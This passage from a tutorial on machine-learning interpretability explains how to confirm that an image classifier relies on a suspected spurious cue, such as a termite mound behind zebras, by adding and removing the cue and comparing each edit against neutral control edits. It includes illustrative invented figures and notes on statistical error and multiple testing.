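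The word "water" could also come from the image generator. A generator trained on ordinary photographs will often put water under a duck whether or not the classifier uses water, so counting the items in high-scoring pictures doesn't show which of the two is responsible. A simple check would be to generate the same duck on a lawn and on a pond and compare the classifier's probabilities. Other experiments have already shown that the background matters for Waterbirds, but for an unfamiliar classifier, the items on the list are hypotheses to test.

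### Confirming one suspected cue

Dreyer and colleagues suspected that a skin lesion classifier built on a medical version of CLIP treated a reddish background as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as they expected. But any strong tint might push the classifier towards "not melanoma", and testing an equally strong green tint would help to rule that out.

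A complete test both adds and removes the cue, and compares each edit with a neutral one. Suppose SpRAy groups together some zebra photographs whose maps highlight a termite mound behind the animals. The tester collects 200 photographs of other animals without a mound and makes two copies of each. Using the same program for both, the tester pastes a mound into one copy and a boulder of the same size into the same place in the other. The tester also collects 200 photographs of zebras with a mound and makes two copies of each. With an image-repair program, the tester replaces the mound with plain ground in one copy. In the other, the tester leaves the mound and replaces a bush of similar size, at a similar distance from the animal, with plain ground.

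These invented figures are average probabilities of "zebra":

| | Unedited | Mound edited | Neutral edit | Effect of the mound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other animals, mound added | 2% | 31% | 6% | 25 points |
| Zebras, mound removed | 91% | 78% | 87% | 9 points |

The effect is the difference between the two edited copies. If $x$ is a photograph and $F$ the probability of "zebra",

$$E_{\text{add}} = \text{average of } F(x_{\text{with mound}}) - F(x_{\text{with boulder}})$$

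$$E_{\text{remove}} = \text{average of } F(x_{\text{without bush}}) - F(x_{\text{without mound}})$$

This is the same idea as the background gap, which compares two pasted images. Without the neutral edits, the effects would have appeared to be 29 and 13 points, with four points of each due to the editing.

Both effects are positive, so the classifier relies on the mound. The effect is smaller for zebras, presumably because the stripes alone are often sufficient. If the boulder had also raised the probability to 31%, the classifier might be responding to any large lump on the ground, or to the marks of pasting. Pasting the boulder over a bush-sized gap and repairing the gap again would help distinguish between these two explanations.

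The tester should compute the difference for each photograph before averaging. If these differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 200 photographs has a margin of error of about four points, so an effect of nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. A tester who tries 40 suspected cues at the usual 5% significance threshold should still expect about two false alarms, even if the classifier uses none of them.

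The test also needs new photographs, because the ones that revealed the mound are those in which it stood out most, so they may exaggerate its effect. If removing the mound from the new photographs has no more effect than the neutral edits, the map may have highlighted something that the classifier doesn't use. The tester should first check the repaired photographs, though, because any outline of the mound left in the ground may still work as a cue.
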